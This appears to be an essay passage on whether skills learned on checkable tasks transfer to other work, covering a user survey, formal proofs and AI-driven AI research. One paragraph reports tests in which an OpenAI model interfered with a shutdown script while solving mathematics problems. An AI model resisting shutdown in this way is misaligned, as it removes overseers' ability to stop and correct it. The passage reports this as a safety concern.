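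In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, workers in very different occupations expected AI to take on a similar additional share of their tasks within a year, which suggests broad progress. But people with at least 15 years of experience put the share that AI can already do about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgement and knowledge of the situation. These are the opinions of regular Claude users, not measurements of what models can do.

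None of the comparisons above isolates transfer. A better experiment would give only one of two copies of a model extra training on checkable tasks, then have people judge both copies on work without a checker. The judges should not know which copy produced which result.

Skills can also transfer to exact domains. With access to Lean, the general model Claude Opus 5 solved more of the *Formal Conjectures* test set than AlphaProof. The budgets differed, but the result suggests broad training can help with formal proofs. A developer that restrains its general training might therefore lose ground in exact domains even if it searches for proofs without restraint.

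Bad habits may also carry over. Catalini and colleagues cite tests in which o3, an older OpenAI model, interfered with a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs while solving mathematics problems. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to seven runs. The testers mainly blamed reinforcement learning that rewards models for finishing tasks, though they did not isolate that cause. The example shows why ignoring how a model reaches an answer can be unsafe even when the answer can be checked exactly.

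AI research could make exact domains more important than one would guess from their revenue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Part of this work is checkable, such as making a GPU kernel faster without changing its outputs. A faster kernel can make every later training run cheaper, including training for chat and office work. The size of this advantage also depends on research that a speed test can't check, such as choosing which experiments to run.
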